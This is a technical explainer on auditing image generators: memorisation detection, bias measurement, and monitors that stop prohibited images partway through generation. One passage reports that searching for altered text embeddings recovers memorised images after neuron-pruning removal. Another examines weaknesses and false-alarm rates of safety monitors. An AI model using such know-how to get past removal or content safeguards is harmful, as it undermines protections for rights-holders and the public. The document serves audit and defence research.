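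Averaging the four scores suits prompts that produce a copied training image with every seed. For prompts that do so only occasionally, the auditor can use the highest score instead. This needs its own threshold, because the highest score is larger than the average for ordinary prompts too. In this invented example, the thresholds are 5.2 for the average and 6.9 for the highest score.

| Prompt | Scores from four seeds | Average | Highest |
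|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.1, 5.8, 6.4, 5.7 | 6.0 (flagged) | 6.4 (not flagged) |
| B | 7.9, 3.6, 3.9, 3.8 | 4.8 (not flagged) | 7.9 (flagged) |

Applying both rules could raise the false-alarm rate to 2%. Setting each threshold at 0.5% keeps the total at or below 1%.

When copying is rare, most flagged prompts are false alarms, as in the earlier glasses example. If 100 of 100,000 prompts are memorised, and the test has a detection rate of 98% and a false positive rate of about 1%, only about 9% of the flagged prompts are memorised. The auditor should therefore finish generating the flagged images and compare them with the training data, or with one another if the training data isn't available.

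### Measures of sharpness

Jeon and colleagues explain the same score through the shape of the probability distribution. A memorised image forms a narrow peak in the distribution, where a small change to the latent makes the latent much less probable. The curvature k of the log-probability measures how narrow the peak is. For a Gaussian, k is 1 divided by the variance.

The network's noise estimate, divided by −s_t, approximates the slope of the log-probability. Take one direction in which the distribution has curvature k without the prompt and k_c with it, and the same centre in both cases. At a distance x from the centre, the slopes are −kx and −k_c x. The average of x² with the prompt is 1/k_c, so the average squared difference between the slopes is

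(k_c − k)² / k_c

Wen's score therefore grows when the prompt sharpens the peak. Jeon and colleagues multiply the difference in slopes by the difference in curvature, which raises the exponent from 2 to 4 and gives more weight to the directions that sharpen most. Suppose k is 1 in every direction. With the exponent of 2, an ordinary prompt that raises k to 1.1 in 1,000 directions scores 9.1, while a memorised prompt that raises it to 2 in ten directions scores 5. With the exponent of 4, the scores are 0.09 and 5, so the memorised prompt ranks higher.

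Assuming equal centres leaves out the shift from μ to x*, which is the main effect at the first step according to Kim, Kim and Lee. So a high score at that step is better evidence of a strong pull from the prompt than of a narrow peak.

*Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (Asthana and Belagiannis, 2026) adds a measure of direction to Wen's score. Near the end of a memorised run, the prompted and unprompted distributions should peak at the same image, so guidance should push in the direction the unprompted network already favours. The paper measures this agreement without denoising, by giving the network pure noise with the timestep for a nearly finished image. The network never sees that combination in training, so support for the measure comes more from its results than from the theory.

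The next table compares the three scores at the first step, again at a 1% false-alarm rate. The times are for ten prompts.

| Score | Stable Diffusion 1.4: one seed | Four seeds | Stable Diffusion 2.0: one seed | Four seeds | Time, version 1.4, four seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 89.6% | 94.4% | 73.9% | 87.6% | 1.2 s |
| Jeon and colleagues | 90.8% | 98.2% | 74.0% | 89.5% | 19.4 s |
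| Asthana and Belagiannis | 93.5% | 98.4% | 79.1% | 89.0% | 3.4 s |

The newer scores are useful when the auditor has to decide before any denoising. If the auditor can wait five steps, Wen's score with four seeds detects 97.8% in version 1.4, which is about as good as the newer scores, and 91.7% in version 2.0, which is better than they do.

### Finding the copied region

*Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (Kim and Lee, 2026) measures curvature separately at each position at the final step, because a single score can't show which part of a picture is a copy. High curvature alone is a poor sign of copying, since a plain black background is as predictable as a copied region. The method therefore subtracts the curvature measured without the prompt. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, averaging the resulting map over all positions and four seeds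 detected 98.2% of memorised prompts, compared with 8.2% before the subtraction.

Mahajan, Nandan and colleagues (2026), in *JaRS*, avoid the unprompted run. They add a small constant to one channel of the whole noisy latent and measure how far the predicted clean image, multiplied by a_t, moves at each position. In an ordinary region, a slightly brighter picture is just as plausible, so the prediction moves by about the same amount. In a copied region, it hardly moves. For N positions that share one unknown brightness with variance τ², the ideal response is

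g = N a_t² τ² / (s_t² + N a_t² τ²)

With N = 100 and equal signal and noise coefficients, g is 0.99 when τ = 1 and 0.20 when τ = 0.05, where the model is nearly certain of the brightness. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 at 30% progress, the median response was 0.88 in ordinary images and 0.41 inside copied templates. The resulting maps matched the known templates with a mean IoU of 0.969, compared with 0.900 for Kim and Lee's prompt-based subtraction.

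The same measurement at 10% progress, averaged over four seeds, detected 87.3% of memorised prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 97.1% in version 2.1. It takes eight extra runs of the network for a latent with four channels. The threshold can be set using ordinary images alone, but Mahajan and colleagues needed known copies to choose which steps to measure.

They also trained a small diffusion transformer on faces, using flow matching and no prompts. They planted a watermark in 10% of the training images and added 100 duplicates of each of 20 others. Detection in this model worked best at 60% progress, and the method detected only 48.3% of the planted copies at a 1% false-alarm rate. There may be little to detect early on because there is no prompt to select the copy at the start.

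In *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories*, Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues (2026) studied when a copy becomes unavoidable in such runs. They define a memorisation basin as the set of noisy images from which changes below a chosen size at each remaining step can't prevent the copy. In a small model trained on 4,096 faces, the network's response to changes in its input became concentrated in one direction around the point where a run entered the basin, then spread out again. Their fast detector uses a late, nearly clean image, so it can't stop a generation early. It detected 90% of copies with 11% false alarms in a standard diffusion model, but only 40% with 6.5% false alarms in a flow matching model.

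### A few neurons or the whole network

If a few neurons held each memorised image, a developer could remove the image by switching off those neurons. The method proposed in *Finding NeMo* (2024) looks for neurons in the cross-attention value layers that are unusually active on a memorised prompt, tests how each one affects the copying, and disables those responsible. Another method, Wanda, disables about 1% of the weights in certain feed-forward layers.

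Several of the same researchers later challenged the idea in *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025). They searched for other inputs that still produce the image after this treatment, changing the text embedding (the list of vectors that represents the prompt inside the model) instead of the words. The table gives the share of images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduced with at least one of ten seeds.

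| Model | Original prompt | Altered embedding |
|---|---|---|
| After NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| After Wanda | 0% | 72% |

They also ran the search on training images that the model had not memorised, because a search that could make the model produce any picture would not be evidence of memorisation. The search reproduced almost none of these images.

Their case against localisation has three parts. First, 100 searches from random starting points all found embeddings that produced the same memorised image, and these embeddings were widely scattered. Second, the activations these embeddings caused differed from one another about as much as the activations for prompts that copy different images. Third, when the embedding changed, the weights Wanda selected for the same image overlapped by less than 60% in most layers. NeMo's selections overlapped more, but in three of the seven layers it selected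 nothing, which the measure counts as perfect agreement.

There is strong evidence that these methods block one route to the image and leave others open. This is weaker evidence that the image is stored throughout the network, because different routes could lead to a shared component that neither method targets. However, Kowalczuk and colleagues found that removal worked much better when they fine-tuned all the weights against many altered embeddings, after which the search recovered only 2% of the images.

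For a hosted service that accepts only text, blocking the known prompts may be enough to stop ordinary users from generating a memorised image, if no other wording produces it. Blocking prompts offers little protection once the weights are public.

### Copies the tests can miss

Partial copying lowers the score. In the example with distances from μ, a template covering a quarter of the picture would put the prompted prediction about 73 away, between 40 for an ordinary prompt and 128 for a full copy. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention* that the detectors of the time did much worse on partial copies. Mahajan and colleagues have since perfectly separated prompts with verified template copies from ordinary ones in Stable Diffusion 1.4. But the known templates in that model cover 56% of the picture on average,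 so this result is weak evidence that detection would work on a copied area as small as a logo or a face in a crowd.

Copied style is even harder to detect, because a prompt for a painter's style leaves the layout open, so different seeds give different pictures and no region stays fixed. Kim and Lee say that their measure doesn't capture this kind of copying or a celebrity's likeness.

The tests also cover only the prompts that someone runs. Some memorised images appear in response to another image's caption, so even testing every training caption with a few seeds could miss copies.

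The main gap in testing newer models is the lack of known examples of memorisation. The detection rates in the tables come from Stable Diffusion 1 and 2. Kowalczuk and colleagues describe version 1.4 as the only model with a comprehensive public set of memorised prompts, and note that newer models train on data with fewer duplicates. An auditor of FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3.5 can use ordinary prompts to set the false-alarm rate, but can't estimate what share of memorised images the test detects. Fine-tuning a copy of the model on planted images would give an estimate, although those images may be easier or harder to detect than ones memorised in the original training.

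Distilled models that produce guided images in a single pass also lack separate unguided outputs to compare. An auditor could still compare the model's outputs for a prompt and an empty prompt, using a new threshold. But Ziv and Sharif's comparison of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Turbo suggests that distillation changes both the direction and the size of the difference between these outputs, so the score may not work on distilled models. Mahajan and colleagues' method needs no unprompted output, but they leave extending it to single-step generators for future work.

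## Planning an audit of an image generator

An auditor may have to look for memorised images, incompletely removed concepts or other problems. In each case, the auditor should settle five things before generating any images: the question, the access available, the denoising steps to examine, the evidence that would answer the question, and what to report. Social bias is the main example here because researchers have audited it from finished images, from denoising runs and from inside the network.

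### Turning a concern into a question

To judge whether a generator is biased, an auditor has to choose an attribute, a set of prompts and a reference to compare the images with. In practice, many auditors start less formally. For *Vipera* (2026), Huang, Deng and colleagues interviewed five people who had audited AI systems. The interviewees typically reviewed about ten images at a time, mostly by eye. One had generated around 30 images for each of ten occupations.

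Ten images can suggest a problem but are too few to measure it precisely. If three of ten images of lawyers show women, the 95% Wilson interval for the true share of women runs from 11% to 60%. If 30 of 100 do, it runs from 22% to 40%.

Vipera charts the objects and attributes in a set of images and uses a language model to suggest further prompts and criteria. In a test with 24 participants, this guidance led people to examine more prompts, images and criteria. But trying more criteria produces more false findings. If an auditor tests 20 unrelated criteria at the 5% level on an unbiased generator, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. A problem found while exploring therefore needs a second test on new images.

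The demographic mix against which an audit compares generated images is a policy choice. About 5% of US lawyers are Black, so a generator that matched this share would accurately reflect the profession but be far from equal representation. Whoever commissions the audit should choose between these standards before seeing the results.

### What each level of access allows

| Access | What the auditor can do | Use in a bias audit | What remains unknown |
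|---|---|---|---|
| Finished images only | Vary the prompt and count the results | Compare the people shown with a reference | Whether a skew comes from the network, a hidden rewriting of prompts or a filter |
| Control of the seed, guidance and prompt during a run | Repeat a run with one change, or switch prompts partway | Find when gender or age settles and whether guidance shifts the balance | What the network represents |
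| Intermediate latents | Decode partial images and train monitors on them | Follow an attribute through the run | Information in activations that the latents don't show |
| Full weights | Record and change activations, train probes and dictionaries | Find features linked to gender and test their effects | How a hosted service behaves if it adds rewriting or filters |

Many current generators have open weights. An Alibaba team used five of them for *InGuard* (2026), a safety system: InternVL-U and versions of FLUX.2, HunyuanImage, Qwen-Image and Z-Image. All five denoise latents, so every row of the table is possible in principle. Google's Imagen 4 is closed, so an outside auditor sees only its images.

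Some generators have no denoising run to examine. In 2025, OpenAI described the image generator built into GPT-4o as autoregressive, meaning it produces an image piece by piece, as a language model produces text. In a mixed design, where a diffusion network turns an autoregressive model's output into pixels, the denoising steps cover only the last part of the computation. Providers of closed models don't always disclose the design, so an auditor should ask before planning tests of individual denoising steps.

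An auditor who uses someone else's service may also need to check which model it runs. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization*, use prompts on the border between two concepts. When they blended the text embeddings of "corgi" and "bagel", Stable Diffusion 2.1 switched from dogs to bagels at blends of 35 to 65% bagel, and another model, Dreamlike Photoreal, at 60 to 75%. A prompt on one model's border gives mixed results there and consistent results elsewhere. If a share r of the images departs from the original concept, the consistency score is

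C = |2r − 1|

A low score suggests that the service runs the claimed model. With the ten images used in the test, even a perfectly balanced prompt scores 0.25 on average instead of 0. The model's owner has to supply the prompts, because finding them requires the weights.

### Measuring bias in finished images

Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, compared the apparent race of generated people with US census data without mentioning race in the prompts. Each prompt instead named an occupation, a place or a surname as a proxy for race, as in "A person from Baltimore". US anti-discrimination law already uses such proxies as evidence. With 50 prompts of each kind and 100 images per prompt, they generated 15,000 images from each of three models. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose AI model, to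 classify each person's apparent race.

The table gives the average total variation distance between the generated and census shares, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

| Prompts | FLUX Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.299 | 0.325 | 0.412 |
| Occupations | 0.330 | 0.313 | 0.420 |
| Surnames | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.523 |
| All | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.452 |

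Even a generator that matched the census shares perfectly would not score zero, because 100 images are a small sample. If the census shares were 60, 19, 12, 6 and 3%, chance alone would produce an average distance of about 0.06. The measured distances are much larger, but the difference between FLUX and Imagen is negligible. Scores vary so much from prompt to prompt that choosing a different 150 prompts could easily move either average by 0.02.

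The overall score, which measures distance from the census, also doesn't show what kind of bias each model has. All three models generated too few Black people relative to the census. Imagen fell short of the census share for every prompt where that share was above 5%. Stable Diffusion was furthest from the census but produced the widest range of skin tones. On a lightness scale from 0 to 100, the people classified as Black averaged 31.5 in Stable Diffusion, 48.0 in FLUX and 50.1 in Imagen.

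The classifier is the weakest part of the measurement. On 300 images, two members of the research team agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.786, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Their average kappa with Gemini was 0.715. For the Hispanic category, agreement among all three was only 0.463, and Gemini often chose it for people whom the human raters considered white. Mucher and colleagues therefore treat their results for that category as unreliable.

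### Auditing many guidance settings

Changing the guidance scale can change the balance of men and women in the images. Testing this directly requires generating a new set of images at every guidance scale. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of these images with a small model of how one attribute changes during denoising. The auditor needs complete denoising runs from the provider, but not the image generator's weights.

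One study generated 50-step runs from Stable Diffusion 1.5 for three prompts, about a lawyer, a librarian and a scientist. It decoded the latent at each step and used CLIP to score how masculine the person looked, from 0 to 1. It then trained a transformer to predict the next score from the guidance scale and up to 25 earlier scores. The transformer can simulate the scores of new runs without producing any images.

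The audit finds the guidance scale w at which the average score ρ is furthest from equal representation:

Φ = max over w of |ρ(w) − 0.5|

The generator passes if the whole confidence interval for Φ is at or below 0.10 and fails if the whole interval is above 0.10. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. Rahman and colleagues also audited StayFair, a version of the model with altered guidance.

| Prompt | Standard model | Verdict | With StayFair | Verdict |
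|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.367–0.468 | Fails | 0.162–0.263 | Fails |
| Librarian | 0.405–0.506 | Fails | 0.338–0.439 | Fails |
| Scientist | 0.068–0.168 | Inconclusive | 0.041–0.142 | Inconclusive |

These intervals cover sampling error in the simulated scores but not errors in the simulator itself. On guidance scales outside its training data, the Wasserstein-1 distance between simulated and real scores ranged from 0.010 to 0.093. This distance is an upper limit on the error in the average, so the average could be wrong by almost the whole tolerance of 0.10. The lawyer result for the standard model would not change, because the largest distance for that prompt was 0.056, but the scientist result could.

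A simulated run takes 0.259 seconds and a real one takes 5.035 seconds, so simulation is 19.4 times faster. But the method needed 6,000 real runs per prompt, 4,800 of them for training, and testing the unseen scales took 1,600 more. Generating 1,000 images at each of eight scales would take 8,000 real runs. The method therefore saves little time in a single audit of this size, but is worthwhile when the auditor reuses the simulator for many more settings.

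An average CLIP score doesn't give the share of images that depict men. An average of 0.5 could mean that half the images score 0 and half score 1, or that every image scores 0.5. An auditor should report the spread of scores, or count the images on each side of a tested threshold.

### What internal evidence adds

With full weights, an auditor can look for features behind a skew. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained one sparse autoencoder for all denoising steps at the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion, and another for P2, a face generator that takes no prompt. They also trained a small classifier F to predict gender, age or race from the activations. A feature's score estimates its contribution to that prediction:

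S_i = (z_i − z_i′) ∫₀¹ ∂F(z′ + α(z − z′))/∂z_i dα

Here z is the list of feature strengths and z′ is a baseline, such as all zeros. The integral averages the classifier's sensitivity to feature i as all the strengths rise from the baseline to their actual values. Shi and colleagues added up these scores over images and steps, selected the highest-scoring features, and changed their strengths during generation.

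They measured bias as the distance between the generated shares and equal shares. For two groups this is √2 |p − 0.5|, where p is one group's share. A bias of 0.564 therefore means a split of about 90 to 10, and 0.046 means about 53 to 47. The last column gives the best result from the other methods they tested.

| Generator and attribute | Original | Features changed | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
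| P2, gender | 0.226 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| P2, age | 0.592 | 0.401 | 0.511 |
| P2, race | 0.718 | 0.447 | 0.317 |
| Stable Diffusion, gender | 0.564 | 0.046 | 0.050 |
| Stable Diffusion, age | 0.752 | 0.049 | 0.052 |
| Stable Diffusion, race | 0.558 | 0.401 | 0.175 |

The method worked well for gender but less well for race, where other methods came closer to equal shares. A comparison on P2 showed that the dictionary helped keep the images intact and the scores helped identify the features that affected gender balance. Using the scores to select ordinary neurons lowered the gender distance to 0.072 but worsened image quality, with FID rising from 33.4 to 41.7. Using them to select dictionary features lowered the distance to 0.002, with an FID of 31.9. Selecting the most active features without the scores raised the distance to 0.303.

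The internal evidence also showed what the model associates with gender, which a count of men and women would not reveal. Some features controlled short hair or a moustache, and others controlled poses such as a side view or a lowered head. The side-view feature affected both gender and age, because side-view pictures often showed older men.

These results don't prove that the features caused the original skew. For age and race, and for Stable Diffusion generally, the method picks a group at random with equal probability and strengthens that group's features. Any reliable control over gender could balance the images this way, whatever made them unbalanced. A stronger test would remove the features from otherwise unedited runs and check whether the skew shrinks.

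### Choosing the steps

Shi and colleagues changed the features at every step, so their results don't show when the skew arises. In the prompt-switching experiments, age and gender settled around the middle of denoising. An auditor could start there, measure when these attributes settle for the prompts under audit, and apply the same feature change only before, during or after that period.

Partial images alone may not be enough to find the right steps. Rahman and colleagues compared pairs of runs whose masculine scores differed by less than 0.005 at 30% progress, yet the final scores within those pairs differed widely. Either the gender was not yet determined at that point, or the latent was too noisy for CLIP to detect it. A probe on the activations could help distinguish between these explanations, which is a good reason to request the weights. On a four-step model, the same plan can locate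 a change only to the nearest quarter of the run.

### Stopping an image before it is finished

A provider may want to stop generating a prohibited image partway through denoising, which saves computation and keeps anyone from seeing it. Several monitors are designed to do this, and an auditor may have to judge how well they work.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, detect a prohibited concept using the two passes that guidance already requires, one with the prompt and one without. At one block, they subtract the activations without the prompt from those with it, then compute the mean and root mean square of each channel of the difference. They give these numbers to a linear classifier at 10, 20 and 30% of the way through denoising. They trained the classifier on 144 examples of the prohibited concept and 256 harmless ones.

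Two other monitors use the network's output and the latent, respectively. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) classifies the predicted noise. *FlowGuard* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) turns the noisy latent into a rough picture with a linear formula, removes its high frequencies, and classifies the result.

| Monitor | Source of the labels | Progress | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
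| Li, Wu and colleagues | Prompts | 10% | Detects 88.4% for nudity, 85.2% for violence |
| Li, Wu and colleagues | Prompts | 30% | Detects 92.2% |
| Li, Wu and colleagues | Prompts | 10, 20 and 30% together | Detects 94.5% |
| Yang, Huang and colleagues | Prompts | 10% | 91.0% accuracy |
| Yang, Huang and colleagues | Prompts | 30% | 80.8% accuracy |
| Yang, Huang and colleagues | Prompts | 100% | 90.3% accuracy |
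| Yang, Fan and colleagues | Finished images | 40% | 74 to 91% accuracy on nine generators |

The detection rates in the first three rows are averages over five generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Z-Image, with 5% false alarms allowed on ordinary prompts. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) describes another monitor, which reads early U-Net features. In the comparison by Li, Wu and colleagues, its detection rate was 76 to 87%, depending on the generator.

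The source of the labels affects what these figures mean. Li, Wu and colleagues count a prompt as unsafe even if the resulting image is harmless, so their monitor may be detecting unsafe prompts rather than unsafe images. The predicted-noise monitor is probably also detecting prompts, because its accuracy falls between 10% and 30% of the way through denoising, while the image is becoming clearer. In addition, its harmless training prompts were all photo captions, while its unsafe ones were written for image generators, so it could have learned to tell the two kinds of writing apart.

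FlowGuard gives better evidence about the picture itself, because its labels come from finished images. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe images it flagged with the share of flagged images that were unsafe, rose from about 0.75 early in denoising to 0.95 at the end. On Stable Diffusion XL, which was not in its training data, it detected only 66% of unsafe images 40% of the way through denoising. The published rates imply that it also flagged about 16% of that model's safe images.

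InGuard checks the predicted clean latent about halfway through denoising and skips 50 to 56% of the steps when it stops a run. On Alibaba's own benchmark, the full system reached a safety rate of 97.9 to 98.8%. That system also screens prompts and alters risky ones before denoising, so the rate doesn't measure the halfway check alone.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor detects 95% of bad requests and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, and that one request in 1,000 is bad. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are bad and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also flags 2% of the 99,900 harmless requests, which is 1,998. Only 95 of its 2,093 alarms, or 4.5%, are correct.

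Published monitors would do worse at this base rate. A monitor with the 94.5% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate from the test by Li, Wu and colleagues would be correct in 1.9% of its alarms. The predicted-noise monitor had a 26% false-alarm rate when set to detect 95% of ordinary unsafe prompts 10% of the way through denoising, so only 0.4% of its alarms would be correct.

Monitors also wrongly flag harmless prompts that resemble prohibited ones. The monitor of Li, Wu and colleagues flagged 5.3% of 1,600 such prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3% with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They had first adapted the monitor with 200 prompts from the same benchmark, so the error rate could be higher for harmless prompts that resemble prohibited ones in new ways.

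In the illustration, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be correct. Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor is below this rate takes about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms. Li, Wu and colleagues used 300 harmless prompts in their main test.

A second check also helps. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, 69% of the requests flagged by both would be bad, but requiring both flags would catch only 90% of bad requests. The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since a difficult prompt can mislead both checks. A provider could use the early alarm to send requests for closer checking and refuse only those that the second check also flags.

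Like the memorisation score, a monitor that compares prompted and unprompted activations doesn't suit distilled generators that skip the unprompted pass. The provider would have to add that pass or use a monitor that reads the latent.

### What the law requires and permits

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. The Act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10^25 operations, which a stand-alone image generator may not reach. To evaluate a general-purpose model, the European Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Act doesn't prescribe tests of activations or denoising steps.

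No general UK law requires developers to test image generators for bias, but public bodies have a duty to consider equality. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not doing enough to check its facial recognition software for racial or sex bias. A public body that adopts an image generator could face a similar challenge.

Some content is a crime to create, even for a test. UK law bans making indecent images of children, including realistic generated ones, and also covers stored data that can be converted into such images. Stopping a run before decoding the latent therefore may not make a test lawful. In November 2025 the UK government proposed letting authorised developers and child-protection organisations test whether models can generate these images. Criminal law also differs between EU countries, so permission in one doesn't cover a test in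 another. An auditor without clear legal authority should not try to generate such content, but can review how the provider filtered its training data.

### Setting the verdict and reporting it

Suppose a school district asks whether a generator shows women in 40 to 60% of its pictures of lawyers. With 400 images, the estimate is uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way. If 35% show women, the 95% interval runs from 30.5 to 39.8%, and the generator fails. If 38% do, the interval runs from 33 to 43%, and the result is inconclusive. The auditor should set these rules in advance and keep "inconclusive" as a possible verdict, as Rahman and colleagues do.

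The report should give the model version and say whether the auditor tested the weights or a hosted service. It should also give the prompts, seeds, sampler, number of steps and guidance scale, which others need to repeat the test. The report should list every criterion the auditor tried and give the classifier's agreement with human raters separately for each group, because an overall figure can hide an unreliable category, such as the Hispanic one in the census comparison.

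For internal tests, the auditor should report the layers and steps examined and the size of every change to a feature. If the auditor searches one layer and finds no gender feature, the report should limit that result to the layer and dictionary searched, because the network could represent gender elsewhere.
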